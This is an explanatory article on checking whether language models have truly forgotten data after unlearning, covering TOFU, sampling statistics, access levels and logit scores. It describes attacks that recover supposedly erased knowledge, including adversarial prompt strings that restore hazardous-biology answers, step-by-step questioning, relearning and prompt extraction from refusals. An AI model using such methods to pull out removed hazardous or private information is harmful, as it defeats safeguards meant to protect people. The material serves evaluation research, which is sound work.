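# Checking whether a language model has forgotten: what its outputs show and what its internals show

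## What does it mean to check that a model has forgotten something?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly everything it can do comes from training, in which a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to fit a very large body of writing. Some of that writing should perhaps not have been included, such as a private person's phone number, a copyrighted novel, or a method for making a toxin. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. The developer then usually has to convince somebody else that the unlearning worked, which is a separate problem and about as hard as the unlearning itself.

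Checking a deletion in a database is easy because one can look for the row, but a model has no rows. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate one training example in a model's weights and delete it. A checker therefore needs something to compare the altered model with.

### Three models

The usual definition of unlearning involves three models. The original model is trained on all the data, which consists of a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The unlearned model is the original after an unlearning method has changed it. The retain-only model, which serves as a reference, is trained only on the retain set.

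*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a partly random procedure A, so an original model w is one draw from the models that A can produce on the full data D. An unlearning method M turns w into w′ = M(w, D_f), where D_f is the forget set. The retain-only model w* is a draw from the models that A can produce on the retain set alone. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as finding, among the models a method can reach, the one whose output distribution p_u has the smallest distance D(p_u, p*) from the retain-only distribution p*.

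That distance does not involve the original model. A model can differ greatly from the original and still be far from the retain-only model, so a large change is not in itself a success.

A verifier is a procedure that takes a model and a piece of information and judges whether the model has forgotten the information. Xue and colleagues define it as a yes-or-no function, V(w′, D_f), which equals 1 if no influence of the forget set is detectable. The influence a verifier can detect depends on whether it examines the model's outputs or its internals.

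The retain-only standard also has a limit, because retraining without particular data removes that data's influence but not necessarily the model's ability to produce similar content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman, which may still produce pictures resembling Spiderman because models generalise from the rest of their training data. For a phone number that occurs in one document, removing the data's influence is nearly the same as removing the ability to produce the number. This isn't true of "how to make a toxic molecule", so a developer worried about that may want a model that does worse on the subject than the retain-only one.

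### Exact retraining and its cheaper substitutes

The sure way to get a model that was not trained on the forget set is to train a new one without it. Researchers often call this retraining from scratch the gold standard, though Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks because of the Spiderman example. Retraining a large model can take weeks and millions of dollars, as Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) note in *Unlearning Imperative*, and each new deletion request would require doing it again.

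Some exact methods require less computation because the developer prepares for deletion requests before training. The best known is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data into separate shards, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their outputs. To delete data, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held it. This gives as strong a guarantee as full retraining, but a developer cannot apply SISA to a single large model already trained in the ordinary way.

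Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust its weights for a comparatively small number of steps. They dominate work on language models because the alternatives do not scale to such training runs, according to *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026). Some approximate methods do come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model, but Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all of those belong to older kinds of machine learning and do not carry over directly to generative models. What remains for language models is a family of training recipes without guarantees, and this is why anyone has to check. The recipes that recur in the experiments are these:

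- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next words a low probability; gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set.
- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on examples from the retain set, so that the rest of the model suffers less.
- KL minimization also raises the forget-set loss, but keeps the model's predictions on retain-set text close to those of the original model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
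- Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes down the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model, with a loss that flattens out as the probability falls, so the model breaks down much more slowly than under gradient ascent.
- "I don't know" training, also called preference optimization, fine-tunes the model to answer forget-set questions with a refusal.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and output. It drives those for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds those for retain-set text where they were.

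Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their intended effect. Gradient ascent and related methods such as NPO are meant to remove information from the model. Refusal training and RMU are meant only to suppress it, so that the model no longer expresses the information but may still hold it. This classification is useful if the intended effect isn't mistaken for the actual one. Ren and colleagues found no theory guaranteeing that gradient ascent removes information, and they cite growing evidence that in practice it may only suppress it.

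### TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors

If retraining is too expensive, it can't serve as the standard for checking unlearning either. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, treats retraining as infeasible for modern language models and finds that evaluations rely on proxy measures instead. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by testing unlearning on facts about invented people.

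They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 authors who do not exist, each with 20 questions and answers. In an early trial batch, births clustered around 1975 and titles were full of "echoes" and "tides", so for the final version they fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They then gave two existing models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, a short extra round of training (fine-tuning) on the resulting 4,000 question-answer pairs. Because the authors are fictitious, the models could have learned about them only in this round. Producing a retain-only model takes just one more short round, with some authors left out. The forget sets contain 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

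An unlearned model's score needs to be compared with the reference model's. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it was trained on the profiles and 0.98 afterwards. It presumably scored as high as 0.36 without that training because the answers repeat names and phrases from the questions. An unlearned model that scores 0.36 may therefore retain nothing about the authors, while a score of zero means that unlearning has damaged the model.

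For their main test of forgetting, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each forget-set question. They divide the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer in the same format, adjusting for length. The ratio is low if the model favours the correct answer. They then compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retain-only model using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A high p-value means the test does not distinguish the two models. For two versions of Llama-2-7B, one trained on all the authors and the other without 10% of them, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the measure separates models that learned the facts from models that did not.

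None of the four methods tested (gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and "I don't know" training) reached even p = 0.05 on the smallest forget set. This failure is more striking because the set has only 40 questions, and a test is less likely to detect differences in a small sample. On the larger sets, some models scored well but had become unusable for anything else.

TOFU has since become what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. It makes verification relatively easy because the model learns the facts in one short burst of training, from one clean source, and the evaluator knows exactly what they are. Information about a real person may be scattered through trillions of words of training data, with no retain-only model for comparison. A verifier that fails on TOFU is therefore unlikely to do better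 outside it.

### Three things that "it forgot" can mean

A claim that a model has forgotten a fact can be any of three claims, and they get harder to establish in this order:

1. The model does not output the fact when someone asks for it.
2. Nobody can make the model output the fact, whether by rewording the question, by asking many times or by training the model a little further.
3. The model matches one that never learned the fact.

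Carmen Montenegro, one of TOFU's invented authors, writes mainly historical fiction. Suppose someone asks three models for her genre, and they assign the possible answers the following probabilities, which are made up for illustration.

| Answer | Original model | Unlearned model | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical fiction | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Romance | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| All other genres together | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

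Assume that no single genre in the last row is more probable than romance in either the unlearned or the retain-only model. If each model outputs its most probable answer, both answer "romance", so their texts are identical and the first claim holds. The third claim fails badly, because the unlearned model gives the true answer almost five times the probability that the retain-only model does, and the retain-only model has no information about Montenegro. Maini and colleagues use the term "illusion of forgetting" for cases where the visible answer becomes wrong but the probability of the right one stays high.

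The second claim fails here as well. If the person asks five times and the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it has about a 91% chance of answering "historical fiction" at least once. The retain-only model has about a 34% chance of doing the same by luck. Getting the right answer once is therefore weak evidence that the model still contains the fact, at least for facts with few plausible answers. It is stronger evidence for a fact like a phone number, which is very hard to guess.

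The gap between the first two claims also appears in real models. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU in which a model treated with gradient ascent gave a false answer to a full forget-set question but the correct answer when the prompt contained only part of the question. They also report that further training can bring forgotten content back even when the new training data does not include it.

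A model can also fail the third claim by making the true answer too unlikely. Suppose an unlearning method had pushed the probability of "historical fiction" down to 0.0001. Asking repeatedly would no longer recover the answer. But the retain-only model still gives that answer a probability of 0.08, so a model that avoids only the true genre carries a trace of what it was supposed to forget. Cruder damage is also a mismatch. When Maini and colleagues asked a model treated with KL minimization about the future plans of Raven Marais, another invented author, the reply degenerated into "running running running". No retain-only model would answer like that, but the reply is little evidence of hidden knowledge of Marais.

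A mismatch with the retain-only model can mean residual knowledge (forget-set information that someone could still read out or restore) or breakage. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes asking whether the remaining difference is random or structured, which seems the right question, though it isn't always easy to answer. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, sets a related standard that a faithful measure should separate models that contain the target knowledge from models that never learned it.

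Two retain-only models trained from different random starting points will give somewhat different probabilities, as Maini and colleagues point out, so it is fair to compare the model being checked with the range of models that retraining could produce, rather than with a single one. The check also has to specify what should match. Two models might produce the same text but give different probabilities, as in the table, or agree in both and differ in their internals.

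### One question's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which all go through the same stages to turn a question into an answer. One example is Llama-2-7B answering the question about Montenegro's genre.

The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, and replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each of which applies attention and then a small network. Attention lets each position take in information from the positions before it. The model computes a weight for each earlier token, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes the information from those tokens in those proportions. The end of the question can therefore draw on the name "Carmen Montenegro" near its middle. Each layer runs 32 of these mechanisms in parallel,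 called attention heads, each with its own weights. The small network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

After the last layer the model uses only the final position. It multiplies the hidden state h there by a large matrix W, and the result, z = Wh, contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

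p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model appends the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

Each stage passes on less information than it receives. For a 15-token question, the 32 layers produce about two million hidden-state numbers. The model then computes 32,000 logits and outputs one token. In the example above, the unlearned model chose "romance" over "historical fiction" because of a difference of about 0.08 between their logits (treating each answer as one token), but the output text does not show this difference. Softmax also loses information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The overall level of the logits therefore cannot be recovered from the probabilities.

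Information can be present in a model's earlier layers and absent from later ones. An unlearning method that mainly alters the last layers could change every answer about a fact while leaving the fact readable in the middle layers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) lists several studies that found forget-set knowledge inside models that seemed to have lost it.

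### Levels of access

What a verifier can inspect depends on what the model's owner allows. A user of a chat service sees only text. Some services also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms. The next level of access adds logits for the entire vocabulary, followed by hidden states and attention weights. The deepest level includes the model's weights and the gradients, which measure how the loss changes with a small change in each weight. Someone who has the model's weights can compute everything else and can also train the model further.

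People who write about audits group these levels as black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they draw the lines in different places. The third column below uses the scheme from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Access | What the verifier gets in the Montenegro example | Charnock and colleagues | Usage from here on |
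|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Romance" | Black-box | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | 0.41 for "romance", perhaps 0.38 for the runner-up | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Full logits | A raw score for each of 32,000 tokens | Grey-box to view, white-box with full access | Black-box |
| Hidden states and attention | The vectors and attention weights at every layer | Grey-box to view, white-box with full access | White-box |
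| Gradients and weights | The model itself | White-box | White-box |

Their scheme builds on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which counts access to both sampling probabilities and neuron activations as grey-box and notes that grey-box access varies in degree. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts, with no view into the model.

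Researchers disagree about whether a check that uses raw logits is black-box or white-box, and both labels appear in one recent shared task. *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, in which teams built competing verifiers. The organisers apply the label "black-box" to their own baseline, which averages the model's logits at each step of its answer, but "white-box" to a competing system that also uses logit statistics. That system's designers, Berta and Cerquitelli, agree, and in *Eraserhead at SVELA* they list "white-box access to model logits" among their method's assumptions.

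Logits can be counted as output, because the only step after them is choosing a token. They can also be counted as internals, because they are only one matrix multiplication away from the last hidden state and reveal something about the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider can work out a model's hidden dimension (4,096 in the example) from returned log-probabilities alone. The organisers' baseline even depends on the average level of the logits, which probabilities do not reveal.

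From here on, a black-box verifier uses only generated text or the model's output scores, including raw logits. A white-box verifier uses hidden states, attention patterns, gradients or weights. This division matches the main question, which is whether a model's internals reveal anything that its outputs do not. Some verifiers that count as black-box under this definition will not run on a commercial service that returns only text, so the exact level of access needs to be stated each time.

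Relearning tests fit neither label well. They briefly retrain the unlearned model to see whether forgotten facts come back faster than a retain-only model would learn them. Xue and colleagues class these tests as black-box because the examiner needs to observe only performance. But the tests also require the ability to train the model, which a user who can only send it questions doesn't have.

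## What can generated text alone show?

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a text-only check. The check needs a prompt that could elicit forget-set information and a rule for deciding whether the reply reveals it.

### Prompts and scores

The most obvious prompt is a question from the forget set, but the checker also has to reword it because the unlearning method may have trained on that exact wording. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which harmless changes to a query changed unlearning scores considerably.

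The result also depends on the kind of question. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on versions of the text with generic words in place of the distinctive ones. Its "Familiarity" score, a GPT-4 rating of how well it could continue Harry Potter passages, fell by 77%. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the fine-tuned model trivia questions. It did about as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and slightly better on short-answer questions. They suspected that Familiarity favored the method, because a high score requires Harry Potter terms, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid.

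Checkers often test for word-for-word memorisation with prefix completion. They split a training passage in two, give the model the first part and see whether it continues with the second. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, in which the model decodes greedily and only an exact match counts. This makes scoring unambiguous, but a model that cannot recite a news article could still answer every question about it.

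Answers to questions need a looser rule. Many evaluations use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the reference answer, allowing gaps. Its recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. The reference answer has 13 words, and only the last two, "Moshe Ben-David", give the name. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) prints the reply of a retain-only model, which repeats the details from the question and then names "Amos Golan". That wrong answer shares ten words with the reference and scores 10/13, or 0.77. The correct name alone would score 2/13, or 0.15.

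For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore prefer an entailment score, in which a second model checks whether the reply implies the reference answer. Other evaluators search the reply for a keyword or use a large language model to grade it.

A ROUGE threshold can also make a low leak rate hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) translated the questions in *TOFU*'s smallest forget set into seven languages and put them to models from four unlearning methods. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, about 3%, scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L. Adversarial prompts in English produced much more leakage, though on a different measure. But 0.3 is a low threshold, since Llama-2-7B averaged 0.36 on the English questions before it was trained on any of *TOFU*'s authors. In German the leak rate was 10% for all four methods, which might only mean that a few questions were easy to score above 0.3 on.

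### Expression and silence

Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget a woman's ten-digit phone number, and the model later prints it beside her name. A model that had never seen the number and picked digits at random would have a one in ten billion chance of printing it in a single reply, and about a one in 10,000 chance of printing it at least once in a million replies. So the model almost certainly still has the number, even if many other prompts failed to produce it.

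If the model does not print the number, much less follows than if it does. The number may be gone, but the model may also have been trained to refuse, may now write gibberish, or might have answered a different prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), several unlearned models reproduced almost none of the text they were meant to forget, but decoders trained on their hidden states still recovered a good deal of it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* describes models that appear to forget and then regain their original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning.

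Generated text can show that unlearning failed, but not that unlearning removed anything. A correct answer doesn't always mean unlearning failed, though, because the answer can come from somewhere other than the forget set.

A model can give a correct answer by guessing. MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, includes a question about the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666. The answer is 669. Reisizadeh and colleagues show the most revealing of 64 replies from several models, and the retain-only model also produced "669". The question makes this easier to guess by supplying the old number, since changing a digit is a natural thing to try. Some TOFU answers can be guessed too. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors, and its accuracy on questions about the others rose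 significantly. The invented authors are unrelated to one another, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

A model may also infer the forgotten answer from facts that the developer meant to keep. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (an earlier paper with the same main title) that a supposedly forgotten fact may persist through correlated information. If a model has forgotten where a man works but retains who shares his office and where that person works, it can infer his employer. A retain-only model could make the same inference, so the unlearning method has not failed by the retain-only standard, although the man's privacy suffers with either model.

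Finally, the prompt may contain the answer. This is easy to spot when the prompt is a sentence and much harder when an algorithm wrote it. Enhanced GCG is a search method that looks for a string of tokens which, placed before any forget-set question, gets an unlearned model to answer. Earlier researchers had used it to reach nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of just under 1,300 four-option questions about hazardous biology, with a string of 100 tokens. Feng and colleagues compare two quantities:

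- Storing the right option for 55% of the questions takes about 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.
- A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The string is therefore long enough to contain the answers, though it may not contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers, but it also used the internals of the original model, which still had the knowledge.

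Feng and colleagues then tried to produce the effect on purpose. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions until it overfitted, used that copy and seven questions to search for a string, and put the string before the questions they gave to the untouched model. The untouched model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the overfitted copy, or it may have helped the untouched model use what it already knew; the experiment does not show which. Either way, the remedy is to run the same prompts on a retain-only model, if one exists, and see how often it gives the "forgotten" answer.

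### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

Most deployed models sample their replies, so the same prompt can produce the fact on one occasion and not on the next. Suppose a fact appears in a share p of the replies to one fixed prompt, with the decoding settings held constant. The chance that n independent replies all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fact appears in 1% of replies, 100 samples give a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance requires 299 samples (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up).

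The same formula also gives an upper bound on the rate when no reply contains the fact. If 300 replies all lack it, the highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. A checker can then state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (For n replies, the bound is roughly 3/n.) The rate could still be 0.9%, in which case about 90 of every 10,000 people who send the prompt would receive the fact. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies that all lack the fact.

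The bound also applies only to that prompt, so a reworded question needs a full new set of samples. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, so sampling 300 replies to each takes 120,000 replies and still tests only one wording per question. At 95% confidence for each question, as many as 20 of the 400 bounds could be expected to be wrong.

A worked case from Hayes and colleagues shows how greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model that had undergone no unlearning, the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 correctly. At the 37th the correct token was only the second most probable, so the model took another and never returned to the passage. When the model instead sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50. A user would need about six tries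 on average, and 17 for a 95% chance. (With access to output probabilities, a checker can compute that 16.2% from a single query.)

When a fact is easy to guess, the checker has to count how often it appears in the model's answers. In the Montenegro example, the unlearned model would answer "historical fiction" about 38 times in 100 and the retain-only model about eight times, a difference that is easy to see.

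### What repeated sampling found

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn turned this reasoning into a measure of unlearning in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024). They draw n replies to a prompt, count how many leak (S), and compute an upper bound on the leak rate that holds with probability 1 − α. The bound is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. When S is zero, it reduces to 1 − α^(1/n), the formula used above.

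They applied it to Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. The model seemed to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but with sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound is higher than the observed rate, so this does not mean that 38% of the questions leaked in a tenth of replies, but the result is still far from what forgetting would produce.

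Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 replies to a single TOFU question from models treated with different unlearning methods. Some pairs of models had identical ROUGE-L scores under greedy decoding but very different spreads of scores under sampling. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, the average sampled score over the benchmark matched the greedy one, but greedy decoding missed the variation around that average, where a rare leak would be. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover fixed inputs, not every prompt that someone might try.

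They compared unlearning methods with each other. Reisizadeh and colleagues later included a retain-only model, which changes how the results look. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. When each reply gets an entailment score of 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k replies reveals the fact, averaged over the questions. They sampled 200 replies to each question in TOFU's largest forget set from versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the full probability distribution.

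| Model | Leak rate, 1 reply | Leak rate, 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget. The NPO row supports this less strongly when compared with the retain-only model, which never saw the authors. After NPO, three-quarters of the questions leak within 128 replies, but the retain-only model also "leaks" on 62% of them, through guesses and perhaps some errors by the entailment judge. The excess that might reflect residual knowledge is 12 percentage points for NPO and 21 for gradient difference. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retain-only model at both ends of the table.

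RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples from the model during unlearning and adds whatever leaks to the forget set. It does very well if the goal is to stop anyone from getting the answer by asking the same question repeatedly. But the resulting model is far from the retain-only model, which gives the right answer to most questions by chance at least once in 128 tries. The RULE model almost never does, which means it has learned to avoid those answers.

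Scholten and colleagues had also proposed a remedy, training the model to vary its forget-set replies less. In this test, NPO with that remedy leaked slightly more than plain NPO (0.764 against 0.745 at 128 replies), though the two groups measured leakage differently.

Decoding settings can hide leakage even when a test samples many replies. Temperature controls how flat the probability distribution is, and top-p sampling restricts the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that as the number of replies grew, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant with p at 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but rose with p at 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. If a service samples narrowly, 300 replies may be close to 300 copies of one reply, so finding no leakage in them is weak evidence about what the model would produce under wider settings.

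A broken model can also look like one that has forgotten. On WMDP's biology questions, a model treated with NPO showed no leakage in its free-form answers, however many were sampled, because it wrote gibberish.

### Step-by-step questioning

An evaluator can also ask many different questions around the same fact, rather than sampling repeatedly from one prompt. *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) does this with a procedure called Sleek. A second "support" model that retains the facts answers a forget-set question one step at a time, and each step becomes the answer to a new question. Sinha and colleagues remove near-duplicates, check the remaining questions by hand and put them to the unlearned model. They sort the results into direct (the reply states the fact), implied (a reader could infer it) and indirect (the reply hints at it through related information).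 They score implied cases with a GPT model and the others by keyword.

They tested four unlearning methods on Llama and Mistral models. Opt-Out mostly produces refusals, WHP is a later refinement of the Harry Potter method and UnStar trains on false answers. The fourth was RMU. These are the recovery rates for Harry Potter facts:

| Method and model | Direct | Implied | Indirect | All questions |
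|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-Out, Llama | 62.5% | 35% | 20% | 43% |
| Opt-Out, Mistral | 40% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| WHP, Llama | 27.5% | 37.5% | 40% | 34% |
| UnStar, Mistral | 15% | 17.5% | 0% | 13% |

Sinha and colleagues attribute the 62.5% rate to WHP in their abstract but to Opt-Out in their results. Their text and tables also differ on some of the other WHP figures. For RMU they report a 100% failure rate, but this counts gibberish as failure. The RMU reply they print is a long list of birds and frogs, which shows that the model is broken but reveals no knowledge of Harry Potter.

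The replies are better evidence than the rates. When asked about the students in Harry's house, the model treated with Opt-Out named Neville Longbottom, a name that was not in the question and that nobody could guess. The model clearly retained information from the books, even though it also put Cedric Diggory and Luna Lovegood in the wrong house. In another exchange, the reply repeated the name of Harry's school from the question. A keyword score can count that as recovery unless the manual check catches it. This risk comes from the procedure, in which a model that has the answers writes the questions. There is also no retain-only Llama trained without text about Harry Potter, so nobody can subtract the rate at which such a model would succeed.

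Direct recovery was the most common kind for Opt-Out on both models, so Sleek's success there may come more from asking many plain questions than from indirection. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le added automatically generated endings to prompts and also got Harry Potter details out of models that had passed as unlearned.

### Signs that unlearning took place

Text can also reveal that someone has altered a model, and even what they wanted it to forget, without revealing the forgotten fact.

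Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell an unlearned model from its original. They used WMDP questions, which concern the forgotten subject, and MMLU questions, which test general knowledge. They trained separate versions on the text of the replies and on the model's activations just before the logits. They report accuracy above 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject.

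That figure does not hold for text in general. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper, separates the two versions, and the activations account for much of the success with RMU. From text alone, NPO was easy to detect on Zephyr-7B, at 99–100%, because it degrades the model's writing on every subject. RMU makes a more local change. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a listing of published results, gives these accuracies for RMU on general-knowledge prompts, where guessing would score 50%:

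| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |

When the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on replies about the forgotten subject, its accuracy on general-knowledge prompts fell to 52%, according to Papernotes. Training the classifier also requires sample replies from both the original and the unlearned model, which an outsider may not have. Chen and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one model works on another, but they used activations rather than text.

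Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, go further and recover the forgotten questions. Their attacker sees only text and has no forget set, but does have a collection of retained questions. The attack relies on the fact that models trained to refuse often do so in a recognisable way:

1. The attacker extracts names from the retained questions and turns the questions into templates, such as one that asks where a given person was born. TOFU's 4,000 questions reduce to 74 templates, of which the attack uses the 30 that have short factual answers.
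2. The attacker puts names into templates, sends the results to the model and scores each reply by how much it resembles a refusal.
3. After each reply, the attacker updates an estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is, and uses the estimates to choose the next query. A template that draws refusals for everyone loses weight.
4. Once the suspicious names stand out, the attacker puts them into all the templates and keeps the questions that draw strong refusals.

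Across three unlearning methods, three models and three benchmarks, the attack identified the forgotten names with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. It needed up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying every combination. It assumes that the forgotten people also appear in the retained data. It should work less well on a model that gives plausible false answers instead of refusing, because its score depends on detecting refusals.

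The questions themselves can be sensitive. Au and colleagues imagine a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers other questions about the patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the link.

Someone checking whether a model has forgotten can easily over-interpret such a trace, though. It shows that the model behaves differently from an unaltered one, but the size of the difference does not track how much information is gone. A model trained to refuse may show a very clear trace and still contain all the information. RMU, by contrast, leaves almost no trace in the text Zephyr-7B generates on unrelated prompts. Yet Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which an RMU-treated model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%, after further training on just five examples from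 the retain set.

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that can extract deleted data even after exact retraining, in which the model is trained again from scratch without that data. The attacker needs to be able to query the models from before and after the retraining and see their logits. The retrained model contains none of the deleted data, so the information comes from the old model, and the attacker uses the difference between the two models to identify what was deleted.

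## What do output logits add to the text?

The text shows only which token the model picked, while the output logits also show how likely it was to pick each of the others. In the Montenegro example, a single query shows that the unlearned model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 38%. A checker who sees only the text has to estimate that figure from dozens of replies.

For common answers, reading the output layer mainly saves the effort of sampling replies. For rare answers, it can make an otherwise impractical check feasible, because an answer with a probability of one in a million takes about three million replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At each step, raw logits give the probabilities plus one more number, the overall level of the logits.

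### Scores built from the output layer

Most output-layer scores start from a known answer. The checker feeds the question and answer to the model and records the probability the model gives each correct next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which evaluators often adjust for length. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) defines the truth ratio as the probability of the right answer divided by the sum of the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so a high value means the model knows the answer (in the TOFU version, a low value does).

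Two other scores can be computed without knowing the correct answer. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. The top-two gap is the difference between the two highest logits.

The table gives these scores for the invented Montenegro figures, calculated as if each genre were one token and ten other genres shared the remaining probability equally.

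| Score | Original model (retained) | Unlearned model (supposedly forgotten) | Retain-only model (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Loss on the right answer | 0.04 | 0.97 | 2.53 |
| Truth ratio, against "romance" | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Entropy, in bits | 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Top-two gap | 4.6 | 0.08 | 1.3 |

The retained fact is easy to recognise because the model answers correctly with high confidence. The forgotten fact is much harder to tell from the never-seen one. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two would have the same scores, and if it didn't, the forgotten fact could score too high or too low. Scores for never-seen facts also vary, because some facts are easier to guess. So 0.38 is suspicious only because the retain-only model gives the same answer 0.08, and outside a benchmark, most people checking a model have no retain-only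 model to compare it with. Berta and Cerquitelli report that in the SVELA shared task, a baseline built on averaged logits did very well on retained facts and much worse on forgotten and never-used ones.

Another weakness of entropy and the top-two gap is that they measure confidence in any answer, right or wrong. A model that has learned to answer "romance" with 96% probability would look just like the original model on both measures.

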